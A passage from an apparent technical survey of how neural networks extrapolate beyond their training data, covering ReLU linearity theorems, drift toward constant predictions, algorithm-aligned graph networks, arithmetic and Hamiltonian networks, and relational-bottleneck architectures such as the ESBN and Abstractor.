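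Reinforcement learning with partial credit added little to the range of problems the models could solve. On SCAN's length split, Fu and Liu also counted a command as solved if any of ten attempts was right. By that measure, Llama solved 23.8% after ordinary training and 24.4% after reinforcement learning with partial credit. The gap had been much wider with one attempt, so reinforcement learning mainly made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. The reward formula helps explain this, since a right answer has to appear among the eight answers before training can make it more likely. Most of the improvement was on outputs of 24 to 26 actions, just beyond the training limit of 22, and accuracy fell for longer ones.

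## Since 2020: what networks do beyond the range of their data, and when built-in structure helps

When a network predicts a number, researchers can work out how its prediction will change as the input moves away from the training data, as well as count how often it is right there, which is all they can do when it translates commands. Xu and colleagues set out to explain why graph networks, which are built from MLPs, had predicted the motion of physical systems larger than those in training and solved problems on larger graphs, even though Barnard and Wessels (1992) and Haley and Soloway (1992) had shown that MLPs extrapolate badly even on simple polynomials.

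### Straight lines beyond the data

Each hidden unit of a ReLU network outputs max(0, w·x + b), where x is the unit's input, w is its list of weights and b is a constant called its bias. In a network with one hidden layer, as the input moves away from the origin along a straight line, each unit can switch on or off only once. After that, it contributes either nothing or an amount that changes at a steady rate, so the network becomes exactly linear along that line beyond the last switching point. But this argument doesn't show how far out that point is, so the network could still follow a curve well beyond the training data.

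Xu and colleagues prove that the straight line begins much sooner under certain assumptions. Their theorem covers a ReLU MLP with one hidden layer that learns by minimising squared error. It also assumes what theorists call the neural tangent kernel regime: the hidden layer is infinitely wide, the random starting weights have a particular scale, and gradient descent takes infinitely small steps. In this limit, training gives the same result as kernel regression, an older method that compares a new input with every training example using a fixed measure of similarity. Let f be the trained network and v any direction. Then for any h > 0,

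f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → βᵥ × h as t → ∞.

Far enough out in direction v, a further step of length h changes the network's output by about βᵥh. The slope βᵥ is fixed for a given direction, but it can differ between directions and depends on the training data. The network's actual slope is within ε of βᵥ once the distance t along v is of the order of 1/ε.

Suppose a network has learned x² for inputs up to 2 and continues from there in a straight line. The slope of x² at 2 is 4, so at x = 10 the network predicts 4 + 4 × 8 = 36, while the right answer is 100. At x = 100 it predicts 396 instead of 10,000. More training examples below 2 would make the slope at the edge more accurate, but the predictions beyond 2 would still follow a straight line.

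Real networks have limited width and are trained with steps of ordinary size, so Xu and colleagues also tested the prediction in experiments. They trained networks under more than 2,000 combinations of data and settings, picked 5,000 random directions for each, and fitted a straight line to the predictions along each direction, starting at the edge of the training data. The quality of fit, R², which is 1 for a perfect line, was above 0.99 in more than 96% of cases. The function x² itself would score roughly 0.95 over a similar range, so nearly all of these networks' predictions became close to linear almost immediately beyond the training data.

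How a network continues beyond its data also depends on the type of hidden unit. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained networks with 64 hidden units on x² between −3 and 3. Sigmoid units level off for large inputs of either sign, and the sigmoid network's output did too, near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. With GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in transformers, the output kept growing in both directions, with slopes of 5.5 and 5.9, close to the true slope of 6 at the edge of the data. At x = 200, the GELU network predicted about 1,100, while the correct value is 40,000.

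A natural remedy is to use units that already compute the right kind of function. Xu and colleagues tried units that square their input. A two-layer network of these extrapolated quadratic functions well, but a four-layer network did not, because squaring a square gives a fourth power. Both the built-in function and the number of times the network applies it have to match the target.

### Linear targets and missing directions

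The tendency to continue in straight lines helps if the true function is linear. The second theorem of Xu and colleagues covers a target g(x) = β·x under the same assumptions about the network and its training. It also requires the support of the data to contain a connected region that meets every direction from the origin, such as a box or sphere around the origin. As the number of training examples grows, f(x) then converges to β·x for every x, however far x is from the data.

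With d inputs, the infinitely wide network recovers the function exactly from 2d examples if they are d perpendicular vectors and their opposites. For two inputs, these could be, for example, the points (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Xu and colleagues computed the network's predictions for 100 such training sets, and the test error was zero up to rounding error.

Ordinary linear regression needs only half as many examples because every function it can fit is linear, whereas a ReLU network can also fit functions that bend at the origin. If the training inputs are all positive, x and |x| fit the data equally well, so the data do not determine the output for negative inputs. In experiments with up to 32 inputs, errors were much larger when training held one input constant or restricted some inputs to positive values. Xu and colleagues suggest that such gaps in the training data are one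 reason misleading correlations hurt extrapolation. For example, if a set of photographs shows camels only in deserts, it lacks some combinations of features, and therefore the corresponding directions.

The function |x| is a useful test because it is linear along each direction but not overall. ReLU networks can extrapolate it correctly, but in experiments by Xu and colleagues they did so only in some settings. According to Rocha and colleagues, correct extrapolation requires both that the network can represent the true function and that the data identify it among the functions the network can represent. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with 50 teeth, but it can't learn from three of them where the other 47 are.

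### Drift towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a very different pattern in networks that process images and text. As inputs became less like the training data, the predictions often moved towards the same value for every input, usually close to what they call the optimal constant solution. This is the best prediction for a model that ignores its input. For squared error, it is the average output in the training set. For a classifier, it is the share of each class in the training set, so a network trained on ten equally common classes drifts towards giving each a probability of 10%.

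They tested this on eight datasets with three loss functions, using CNNs for images and a transformer for text. The new inputs included noisy photographs, sketches of objects that the training data showed in photographs, and skin images from different countries. To measure how new each set was, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The easier the set was to distinguish, the closer the main network's predictions came to the constant. The result for Amazon reviews is weaker evidence than the rest, because Kang and colleagues kept only the test examples that the network had misclassified, to enlarge the shift. Networks tend to be less confident about examples they misclassify, so this selection could by itself bring predictions closer to the constant.

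Kang and colleagues propose that an unfamiliar input's signal weakens from layer to layer, so the network's output comes mostly from the biases, which don't depend on the input. They think the signal weakens because, after training, each layer's weights respond strongly to only a few patterns of activity, which training inputs usually produce and unfamiliar inputs produce less of. When they set the signal in a late layer to zero, the network's output was indeed close to the optimal constant.

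The two findings are compatible because they involve different kinds of distance. The theorem by Xu and colleagues is about multiplying an input by ever larger numbers. In most of the experiments on drift, the content or style of an image changed while its pixel values stayed in a similar range. The mathematical analysis by Kang and colleagues also assumes inputs of limited size. It uses a ReLU network with no biases in its hidden layers, so doubling the input exactly doubles the signal leaving those layers. The same network can therefore respond weakly to an unfamiliar pattern and still produce an arbitrarily large output if the pattern is scaled up enough.

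The type of network also matters. A classifier's probabilities stay between 0 and 1, however large its internal signals become. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that an infinitely wide network's output also stays within limits if the network includes at least one layer normalisation. Layer normalisation rescales the activities in a layer to a standard average and spread, so multiplying them all by 1,000 makes almost no difference to the result. In their experiments, the outputs of standard networks of ordinary width often grew uncontrollably outside the training range, and adding one such layer largely prevented this.

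We should therefore expect a network's output to grow linearly when its inputs get larger, its output can be any number, and nothing in the network limits its activity. Outputs often drift towards a constant when images or text differ in kind from the training data. Normalisation limits growth but isn't necessary for the drift, since Kang and colleagues saw the signal weaken similarly in networks without it.

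A bounded output can still be wrong, because it cannot follow f(x) = x indefinitely as an ordinary ReLU network can. Ziomek and colleagues used their method to predict the sizes of residues in proteins larger than those in training, and the ages of people from ethnic groups absent from the training photographs. A bounded output suits the age task because human ages have a natural limit.

Predictions do not always drift towards the constant. When Kang and colleagues altered images of digits to fool a classifier, its predictions moved away from the constant. In a network that estimates age from a picture of a face, blurring the picture moved predictions towards the constant, but speckled noise moved them away, towards older ages. The network may have learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can thus strongly activate a learned feature for the wrong reason.

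Where drift does occur, a designer can use it. Kang and colleagues gave a model a reward of 1 for naming the correct class out of ten, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. Averaged over the training set, naming any particular class earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5. As images become noisier, the predictions of a network trained on these rewards drift towards −3.5 for every class, so it declines more often. An ordinary classifier almost never declined and earned much less on unfamiliar images. The constant is useful here as a cautious default, but it contains no information about the image.

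### Matching a network to an algorithm

To explain how graph networks can succeed when MLPs fail, Xu and colleagues compare them with the Bellman-Ford algorithm, which finds shortest paths. Each node keeps an estimate d of its distance from a starting point. In every round, a node u looks at each neighbour v, adds the length w of the connecting edge to that neighbour's estimate, and keeps the smallest total:

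new d(u) = min over v of [d(v) + w(v, u)].

One example is a graph with four nodes and edges S–A of length 4, S–B of length 1, A–B of length 2, A–T of length 1 and B–T of length 5. If each node also counts as its own neighbour at distance zero, the estimated distances from S change as follows, where ∞ means no route is known yet.

| Round | S | A | B | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
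| 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | ∞ |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

In round 2, A's distance from S falls because the route through B is shorter than the direct edge. In round 3, A's new distance brings T's to the final answer of 4, the length of the path S–B–A–T.

Now take a graph network that keeps the smallest message instead of adding the messages up:

new h(u) = min over v of MLP(h(u), h(v), w(v, u)).

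This has the same form as the Bellman-Ford algorithm, so the network carries out the algorithm if the MLP learns to output h(v) + w(v, u). That function is linear, so the MLP can extrapolate it correctly to longer edges and larger distances. The algorithm's nonlinear step, taking the minimum, is built into the network, so the MLP doesn't need to learn it.

A network that adds its messages has a harder task. In round 3, the candidates for T are 4 through A, 6 through B and its existing estimate of 5. Their sum is 15, which isn't enough to determine that the smallest is 4. The MLPs would have to learn a nonlinear function to compensate for the addition. They can approximate one within the range of the training data, but outside that range they become linear and the approximation fails.

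Xu and colleagues hypothesize that a network can extrapolate if its structure or input features already contain the nonlinear steps of the task, leaving only linear steps for its MLPs to learn. They call this linear algorithmic alignment. The structure may matter little for interpolation, because an MLP can learn many nonlinear functions within the range of its data. A good score on familiar inputs is therefore weak evidence that the structure is right.

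### Maximum degree, shortest paths and gravity

Xu and colleagues tested the hypothesis on three tasks. In the simplest, a network has to find a graph's maximum degree, which is the largest number of neighbours any node has. Counting a node's neighbours is a sum, so the only nonlinear step is taking the maximum over all nodes. The training graphs had 20 to 30 nodes and the test graphs 50 to 100. A network that took the maximum in its final step extrapolated well, while one that summed over the nodes instead did not.

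They also have a proof for this task, which covers a simplified network and graphs whose nodes all have the same features. It requires the training graphs to vary enough that no fixed linear relation holds among four numbers computed for each graph: the largest degree, the smallest degree, and each of these multiplied by the number of nodes that have it. A training set of cycles fails this condition because every node in a cycle has two neighbours. The right answer is then always 2, so a network could fit the data without counting anything.

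The experiments broadly agreed with the theorem. Errors were higher after training on cycles, ladder-shaped graphs or graphs in which every node has four neighbours, and low after training on trees or varied random graphs. Training on complete graphs, in which every node connects to every other, also worked well, even though their largest and smallest degrees are equal, which breaks the theorem's condition. The condition is evidently enough for success but not always necessary.

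Xu and colleagues trained networks on shortest-path problems using graphs of 20 to 40 nodes with edge lengths between 1 and 5, then tested them on graphs of 50 to 70 nodes, in one case with edge lengths up to 10. Taking the minimum again worked much better than adding. The training graphs mattered here too, but in a different way. Error was lowest when they had medium density and rose when they were very sparse or very dense. A likely reason in the sparse case is that a tree has only one route between any two nodes, so the network gets little practice choosing between routes.

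The results show extrapolation to larger graphs and longer edges, but not to paths with more steps, because every network ran for three rounds and the researchers chose start and end points whose shortest path had at most three edges. *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (2025) adds theoretical support for this task by proving that a graph network whose weights meet certain conditions approximately performs a Bellman-Ford step on any graph in the class the paper considers.

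The third task was to predict the velocities of three stars that attract one another, in a small-scale simulation. The acceleration of star u is proportional to the sum, over every other star v, of

m_v × (x_v − x_u) ÷ |x_v − x_u|³,

where m is mass and x is position. An interaction network that received only masses, positions and velocities had to learn this nonlinear expression, and it extrapolated poorly to new masses and distances. Xu and colleagues then calculated the expression for each pair of stars and supplied the result as a feature of the edge between them. The MLPs now needed only linear functions, and extrapolation improved.

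During training, the stars were always at least 30 metres apart, but in one demanding test they were between 1 and 20 metres apart. Gravity is 900 times as strong at 1 metre as at 30. However, the new feature is Newton's law of gravitation except for a constant. The network could in principle have computed this feature itself, but providing it supplies the discovery that a physicist would most want the network to make. The experiment supports the explanation for why extrapolation fails, but it is much weaker evidence that graph networks can extrapolate in problems whose laws nobody knows.

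### Equation learners and arithmetic units

A designer can build in several operations and use training to select among them, rather than building in only the one a task needs. *Extrapolation and learning equations* (Martius and Lampert, 2016) does this with a network called an equation learner, whose units compute functions that occur in scientific formulas, such as sines and products. A penalty during training pushes most of the weights to zero, leaving a short formula that people can read. If the formula is correct, it also holds outside the training range.

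*Learning Equations for Extrapolation and Control* (2018) added division to the equation learner. On one test formula, the new version's extrapolation error was 0.01, compared with 0.35 for the original. All the methods compared, including an MLP, could interpolate, but only the new version and Eureqa, a program that searches for formulas directly, extrapolated well in every case. Both found the exact formula every time in one test and about half the time in a harder one. For those last results, the researchers selected the best of several trained models using 40 points from outside the training range. Such points can rule out a formula that fits the training data but goes wrong further out, so the models had some help with extrapolation.

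*Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* (2018) introduced a more specialised design, the NALU, a layer meant to learn addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Because log a + log b = log(ab), a network can multiply two numbers by adding their logarithms and then reversing the logarithm, so it only has to learn a linear step. In the original experiments, standard networks could interpolate on simple arithmetic tasks, but none could extrapolate. On squares outside the training range, the NALU had an error score of 0.0, compared with 47.0 for a network with a variant of ReLU and 25.1 for one with no nonlinear function.

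Those results proved hard to reproduce consistently. *Neural Arithmetic Units* (2020) notes that the NALU does not reliably converge on a solution. *Measuring Arithmetic Extrapolation Performance* (Madsen and Johansen, 2019) investigated this with 4,800 experiments and found that learning to extrapolate arithmetic consistently is difficult, especially for multiplication.

Part of the problem was how researchers had measured success. They had usually reported the average squared error of a single trained model, but it is hard to know how small this error must be before the model counts as having learned multiplication. If a unit computes (ab)^1.01 instead of ab, its answer is only 1.4% too high when a and b are both 2, but 15% too high when both are 1,000. Testing a single model also doesn't show how much the result depends on lucky starting weights, which matters because gradient descent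 can miss the correct solution even when the right operation is built in. Madsen and Johansen instead set a threshold based on the error of a nearly perfect solution, trained models from many random starts and reported the proportion that passed. Even so, *A Primer for Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules* (2021) noted that the field still had no agreed way to measure arithmetic extrapolation.

Comparing two numbers was easier. In *Neural Status Registers*, Faber and Wattenhofer (2020) built a unit that compares numbers the way computer processors do, by subtracting one from the other and checking whether the result is positive or zero. They trained this unit and an MLP of the same size, each with 81 parameters, on all pairs of integers from −10 to 9. The table shows the average accuracy over 100 runs.

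| Comparison | Model | Training range | Around 1,000 | Around 10,000 | Around 100,000 | Around 10¹³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater than | MLP | 100% | 96% | 71% | 49% | 48% |
| Greater than | Status register | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Equal to | MLP | 95% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Equal to | Status register | 99% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% |

The test pairs were at most 5 apart, and 1,000,003 and 1,000,001 differ by the same amount as 3 and 1. Once the network has subtracted, the rest of it works with differences that appeared in training, so the built-in operation in effect turns extrapolation into interpolation. The MLP scored 95% on equality in training because it always answered "unequal", which is correct for most pairs.

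### Hamiltonian networks

Physics offers another kind of structure to build in. In classical mechanics, a function called the Hamiltonian, H, gives the total energy of a system in terms of its position q and momentum p. The motion follows from its slopes:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

A Hamiltonian network learns H with an ordinary network and then uses these two equations to calculate the motion. The value of H changes over time at the rate

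(∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0,

so it stays constant whatever function the network has learned. A network that predicts the motion directly has no such guarantee, and small errors can make the simulated system gain or lose energy as it runs.

Rocha and colleagues describe this as a network that conserves energy exactly but predicts trajectories only approximately. However, the network conserves the energy it has learned, which may differ from the true energy. Suppose a weight on a spring has true energy p²/2 + q²/2, but the network learns p²/2 + 0.6q². If the weight starts at rest at q = 1, the learned energy is always 0.6, while the true energy rises from 0.5 at the start to 0.6 when the weight passes through the middle. A computer simulation advances in small steps, so even the learned energy is usually only approximately constant. The equations themselves keep the learned energy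 constant even far from the training data, but they don't make the learned energy function H correct there.

### Exactness at inference

Rocha and colleagues propose a single criterion for all these cases. They argue that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if its computation is structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data. This means that its parts and operations correspond to those of the process so that the two agree on every possible input by construction. A program that multiplies x by itself meets the criterion for x², apart from rounding. A ReLU network trained on x² does not, even within the training range, because its output is made of straight pieces and x² is curved. A piece 0.1 wide that meets the curve at both ends has a maximum error of 0.0025, and adding more pieces reduces the error but never removes it.

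The criterion applies only at inference, meaning when the model is in use. A system may search for a formula by gradient descent or any other approximate method, as long as it then uses the formula itself to make predictions. An exact calculation can produce a probability rather than a yes-or-no answer, and rounding a network's output to yes or no doesn't make its calculation exact.

Nearly every modern network contains an MLP, yet some of these networks extrapolate in certain respects. Rocha and colleagues therefore add the rule that an output is limited by every fitted component on the path to it, and by no others. They tested this on the function 1/r², where r is the distance of a point from the centre. One model first computed r and then passed only r to an MLP. Since the MLP never received the angle, the rule predicts that the model will handle new angles but not new distances. The model's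 error was 0.049 on familiar points, 0.046 at new angles and 4.88 at new distances. An ordinary network had an error of 2.42 at new distances, so the built-in symmetry did not help there.

Errors from fitted components can also grow when the components are chained. If each of 20 steps doubles any error it receives and adds an error of 0.0001, the final error can be as large as 0.0001 × (2²⁰ − 1), or about 105. A chain of exact steps would add no error.

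In another experiment, Rocha and colleagues used the function sin(x² + y²), with 1,200 training points between 1 and 2.2 units from the centre and test points up to 4 units away. A network with sine units fitted the training data far better than a ReLU network but still had an error of at least 1.1 at new distances. Always answering 0 would have given a smaller error, because the true values lie between −1 and 1. A program that searched through formulas found the exact expression.

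Knowing the formula also helped to identify which distant test points had the same values as points inside the training range. A sine repeats every 2π, so a point where x² + y² is 8 has the same value as one where it is 1.72, which is inside that range. Of the distant test points, 56.3% had such a match. Six neural networks made large errors on these points, yet disagreed with one another far less than the size of their errors warranted. A method that judges reliability by distance from the training data also failed, since it flagged all of these points as uncertain. But using the formula this way depends on having found the right one. Here, the correct formula was recognisable because it fitted the training data almost perfectly, which would not happen with noisy measurements.

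Rocha and colleagues end with an objection to current practice. They point out that in the successful designs, a person chose the structure that makes extrapolation possible, whether the symmetry, Hamilton's equations or the layout of the memory. Giving a network one law of physics does not give it others, so each new domain needs another specialist. Making such a network larger improves only the fitted part. They conclude that scale alone cannot remove the limit and that researchers should aim for systems that find exact structure themselves.

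### Is the criterion more than a restatement of success?

Rocha and colleagues require a model to agree with the true process by construction, which someone can check by inspecting the model before testing it. A criterion that required only right answers would be empty. Theirs can predict the result of the experiment with angles and distances, and also that a ReLU network can continue |x| correctly but not x². Narrower theories already covered both, since the first follows from the symmetry and the second from ReLU networks being piecewise linear. The criterion adds a common way to look for the weak point in designs as different as a Hamiltonian network and an arithmetic unit.

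The criterion is hard to apply to trained weights. Rocha and colleagues treat a ReLU network that has learned |x| as a success, but its slopes are fitted, and a slope of 0.999 instead of 1 gives an error of 10 at x = 10,000. Applied strictly, the criterion excludes nearly every trained network, including those that extrapolate linear functions very well. If small errors are acceptable, someone has to decide how much error is too much and over what range.

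The word "generalises" causes a similar problem. The vision transformer that Tartaglini and colleagues trained on squiggles was also accurate on other styles of image, and most researchers would call that generalisation. Rocha and colleagues reply that high accuracy does not count against them, because their criterion is what a model computes, not how well it scores. To refute their claim, a fitted model would have to agree exactly with a process that is not piecewise linear, on test inputs chosen to make the model fail. The claim that generalisation requires exactness is close to true by definition if only perfect agreement counts as generalising, but probably false if very good agreement is enough.

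They do offer a condition that evidence could meet more easily. They would accept that their account is wrong if performance outside the training distribution kept improving with more data or parameters, on a problem that the network cannot represent exactly, and the improvement did not fade. They also say that the criterion is not a theorem, and they defend it by how well it fits the known successes and failures.

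For transformers, the rule about paths gives little guidance. Every block of a transformer contains an MLP through which the output depends on the input, so every output is subject to the limits of fitted components. But Rocha and colleagues acknowledge that normalisation can keep an MLP's inputs within a familiar range even when the input to the whole network is unusual. The rule shows where an error could arise, but not whether it will or how large it will be, so it can't be used to predict which unfamiliar problems a large language model will solve.

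The objection about who supplies the structure is stronger, and it doesn't depend on the criterion. Minimum and maximum steps, the gravitational feature, logarithms and Hamilton's equations all came from people who already knew what the task required. There are exceptions, such as the networks of Geiger and colleagues, which learned equality without a built-in operation for comparing items. The formula search in *Exactness at Inference* is only a partial exception, because it could no longer find the right formula when Rocha and colleagues removed the sine from its list of operations. They reply that every learner depends on prior assumptions, and that others can at least inspect and change a written list of operations. Systems that write programs extend this approach to a much larger range of possible rules, but people still choose the programming language.

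## Since 2020: networks that separate relations from the things related

Minimum steps and Hamilton's equations each suit a narrow class of problems, whereas many problems depend on comparing items. Relation networks compare items, but they also pass on the items' own features, which can tie what they learn to particular items. Starting in 2020, researchers built networks whose later stages receive only the results of the comparisons.

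### The relational bottleneck

Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023), in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, gave this design its formal definition. Suppose the input consists of N items. A relation function r takes two of them and returns one or more numbers that describe how they are related. For all the items together, this gives the set

R = {r(xᵢ, xⱼ)}, for all i ≠ j.

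A task is relational if, for some choice of r, this set, R, predicts the answer as well as the items themselves do. Formally, I(R; Y) = I(X; Y), where X is the input, Y is the right answer and I measures how much information one quantity gives about another. A relational bottleneck is any mechanism that lets only R through to a network's later stages. It rules out many bad solutions, such as memorising particular items, but on a relational task it still allows a correct one if the network can learn a suitable r.

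The function r must be restricted to comparing the two items, because an unrestricted MLP could return the colour of the first and ignore the second. It is therefore usually an inner product, also called a dot product. An encoder φ turns each item into a list of numbers, or code, and r(xᵢ, xⱼ) = φ(xᵢ)·φ(xⱼ). The encoder selects the features that matter, and the product measures how well two items match on them.

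The sequences dog, cat, dog and car, plane, car give the same relation matrix when the codes are dog = (1, 0), cat = (0, 1), car = (0.6, 0.8) and plane = (0.8, −0.6).

| | First picture | Second picture | Third picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| First picture | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second picture | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Third picture | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If a network has learned to recognise the ABA pattern from this matrix, it will also recognise the pattern in cars and planes, even if no vehicle appeared in training.

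Webb, Frankland and colleagues write that inner products guarantee that later stages depend only on relations. Inner products do make it harder for the features of individual items to reach later stages, but they don't prevent it unless all the codes have the same length. Suppose each code is a single number and three items have the codes 2, 3 and 5. Their pairwise products are 6, 10 and 15, and 6 × 10 ÷ 15 = 4, the square of the first code. A later layer could therefore recover every code except for its sign.

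### A memory with two columns

The first of these networks was the Emergent Symbol Binding Network, or ESBN, which Webb and colleagues introduced in 2020. It has three parts. An encoder turns each image into a code of 128 numbers. A controller, which is a recurrent network, gives the final answer but never receives an image code. A memory with two columns connects them, with image codes in one column and labels written by the controller in the other. (The 2020 paper calls the labels "keys" and the codes "values", while the 2023 review swaps the two terms.)

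The network takes in one image at a time and goes through the same steps for each:

1. The encoder produces a code for the image.
2. The controller takes in what the memory returned for the previous image and produces a label for the current one.
3. The network computes the inner product of the new code with every code in memory and converts the results into weights that add up to one. The closest match gets the largest weight.
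4. It uses these weights to average the labels stored beside those codes. It also attaches a confidence value, which is higher when the match is closer.
5. It stores the new code and the new label side by side.

After the last image, the controller takes one more step and answers.

When the pictures are dog, cat, dog, the memory returns nothing for the first picture. For the cat, it returns the first picture's label with low confidence, because that is the only label stored. For the second dog, it returns the same label with high confidence. The controller receives the same sequence for car, plane, car.

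The confidence value is essential when there are only two images. The memory then holds one entry, whose weight is always 1, so it returns the same label whether or not the images match. When Webb and colleagues removed the confidence value, the ESBN's accuracy at judging sameness fell from 100% to 50%, the level expected from guessing.

Storing a code beside a label is a form of variable binding that needs no tensor product. Training doesn't specify what the controller's labels should mean. Webb and colleagues examined a network trained on only five images and found that the labels it wrote for the first three positions stayed nearly the same when the images were new. The labels had come to mean something like "first image" and "second image".

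### One hundred characters

Webb and colleagues tested the ESBN on 100 images, each of a different written character. They withheld some of the characters, trained on problems made from the rest, and tested only on problems made from the withheld ones. There were four tasks:

- Same or different: judge whether two images match.
- Match-to-sample: given one pair of images, choose which of two other pairs has the same relation, so that AA goes with BB.
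- Distribution of three: a second row contains the same three images as the first in any order, and the network picks the missing one from four options.
- Identity rules: the first row follows an ABA, ABB or AAA pattern, and the network picks the image that completes the same pattern in the second row. This is a visual version of the infant experiment.

For the first task, the researchers withheld up to 98 characters from training, which left two characters and only four possible training problems. For the other tasks, they withheld up to 95, which left five characters and training sets of between 40 and 8,640 problems.

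The six comparison models were a plain recurrent network, two networks with an external memory but no separation between codes and labels, a relation network, a transformer, and PrediNet, an earlier design meant to represent relations explicitly. The ESBN scored at least 95% on every task, however many characters were missing. In the hardest settings, none of the other models scored that high on every task.

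These results depend on an extra step called temporal context normalisation. For each number in the codes, the network subtracts the average over the images in the current problem and divides by their spread. Values of 10, 12 and 10 become about −0.7, 1.4 and −0.7, and so do values of 110, 112 and 110. Because this removes absolute values and keeps relative ones, the step itself biases the network towards relations. The table gives accuracy in per cent with and without it. The transformer is the only rival shown, because no other rival beat it by more than three percentage points in these settings when all had normalisation.

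| Task and characters withheld | Chance | ESBN, with | ESBN, without | Transformer, with | Transformer, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same or different, 95 | 50 | 100 | 49.8 | 100 | 73.7 |
| Same or different, 98 | 50 | 100 | 50.1 | 72.3 | 56.1 |
| Match-to-sample, 85 | 50 | 100 | 50.0 | 99.1 | 86.4 |
| Match-to-sample, 95 | 50 | 95.0 | 51.0 | 79.8 | 49.9 |
| Distribution of three, 85 | 25 | 99.5 | 92.4 | 92.7 | 72.6 |
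| Distribution of three, 95 | 25 | 99.7 | 62.0 | 32.1 | 28.0 |
| Identity rules, 85 | 25 | 99.9 | 97.8 | 92.0 | 85.4 |
| Identity rules, 95 | 25 | 99.2 | 95.2 | 67.1 | 38.6 |

Normalisation helped some of the other models more than it helped the transformer. With 85 characters withheld, it raised the relation network's accuracy from 53.2% to 100% on the first task and from 50.2% to 99.5% on match-to-sample.

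On these two tasks, normalisation largely performs the comparison itself. If two images have identical codes, each number equals the pair's average, so both codes become all zeros. Wherever the codes differ, one number becomes 1 and the other −1. The network then only has to distinguish zeros from 1s and −1s, so it doesn't need to compare unfamiliar images. Match-to-sample works the same way, because Webb and colleagues normalised each pair separately. Without normalisation, the ESBN was at or near chance in these settings, and the transformer usually did better. On the first task, the ESBN failed to learn even its training problems, and Webb and colleagues suggest that more tuning might have helped.

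The other two tasks are better evidence for the architecture, because normalisation over nine images offers no such shortcut. With 95 characters withheld, the ESBN without normalisation scored 95.2% on identity rules and 62.0% on distribution of three. The best competing models with normalisation scored 67.1% and 34.8%. Two of those models also had an external memory, so the advantage seems to come from keeping image codes away from the controller.

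The ESBN's advantage shrinks when the networks train on more items. With 15 characters instead of five, the transformer with normalisation scored at least 92% on every task. The ESBN still learned faster, in 100 to 200 training updates, while the other networks generally needed thousands. It also worked when Webb and colleagues replaced the trained encoder with random, untrained weights, a change that cut the transformer's score on identity rules from 92.0% to 48.6% with 85 characters withheld.

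### CoRelNet and the Abstractor

Each time the ESBN compares a new image with its memory, it computes part of one row of the relation matrix. *On Neural Architecture Inductive Biases for Relational Tasks* (Kerg, Mittal and colleagues, 2022) introduced CoRelNet, which drops the controller and the memory and computes the whole matrix at once. It then converts each row into weights that add up to one and passes the resulting matrix to an MLP, which gives the answer.

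The model was trained to judge whether an arrangement of shapes follows a rule. The training shapes were pentominoes, made of five squares each, and the test shapes included hexominoes, made of six. All models used temporal context normalisation. The table shows percentage accuracy on hexominoes.

| Rule | CoRelNet | ESBN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects are the same | 94.7 | 60.9 | 96.3 |
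| The outer two of three objects in a line are the same | 96.6 | 79.5 | 90.9 |
| Two rows follow the same pattern, such as AAB | 97.7 | 81.1 | 50.3 |
| The darker object is on the left | 99.2 | 49.9 | 96.0 |
| Whether colour matches and whether shape matches | 47.2 | 31.2 | 89.1 |

CoRelNet's clearest advantage over the transformer was in matching patterns across rows. It did badly on the last rule, which has four possible answers and depends on two relations, because its matrix contains only one number for each pair of objects. The ESBN did much worse than in its original tests, so its near-perfect scores there do not carry over to every relational task.

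The result for darker objects shows that some information about individual objects gets through the bottleneck. The inner product of two objects' codes is the same in either order, so it cannot be used to tell which object is darker. CoRelNet must have used something else in the matrix, such as the products of each code with itself or with the codes of the blank cells around the objects.

Altabaa, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Abstractors and relational cross-attention*, built the bottleneck into a transformer module called the Abstractor. In ordinary attention, each item receives a weighted average of information about the features of the others:

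new xᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ v(xⱼ).

The Abstractor computes its weights from the items in much the same way but replaces v(xⱼ) with a vector sⱼ, called a symbol:

new xᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sⱼ.

In the simplest version, each symbol stands for a position in the sequence and contains nothing about the item there. With the weights from the matrix for dog, cat, dog, the third position becomes about 0.42s₁ + 0.16s₂ + 0.42s₃, and car, plane, car gives the same result. In another version, each item's features help select its symbol from a shared list, so the symbol can reflect the item's role. Altabaa and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens the bottleneck.

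The Abstractor encodes the two items in each comparison differently, so it can represent relations that depend on order, such as "greater than". It can also compute several relations at once. Altabaa and colleagues tested it on 64 random vectors placed in a fixed order. They trained networks on half of the 4,096 pairs and tested them on another 35%. The Abstractor learned which vector comes first, as did a version of CoRelNet with two encoders, but the standard CoRelNet and an MLP could not learn the task at all. Every vector had occurred in training, so the experiment tested generalization to new pairs but not to new vectors.

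### Comparing sizes outside the training range

The ESBN's tasks involve new symbols, but a network may also have to compare familiar kinds of object at unfamiliar sizes. *Extrapolatable Relational Reasoning with Comparators in Low-Dimensional Manifolds* (2020) proposes a module for this. It reduces each object's code to one or a few numbers and passes the difference between two objects' numbers to a small network. Several comparisons can run in parallel for different attributes.

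In one experiment, networks had to find the largest number in a set. The training sets contained up to 20 numbers between 0 and 100, and the test sets up to 40 numbers between 100 and 200. The new model's mean squared error was 0.0015, compared with 0.51 for the best rival, which had a built-in maximum step. In another experiment, networks compared two images of simple shapes whose sizes, positions or shades were outside the training range. Accuracy rose from 79.5% to 94.1% for size, from 66.1% to 79.1% for horizontal position and from 78.5% to 97.7% for shade.

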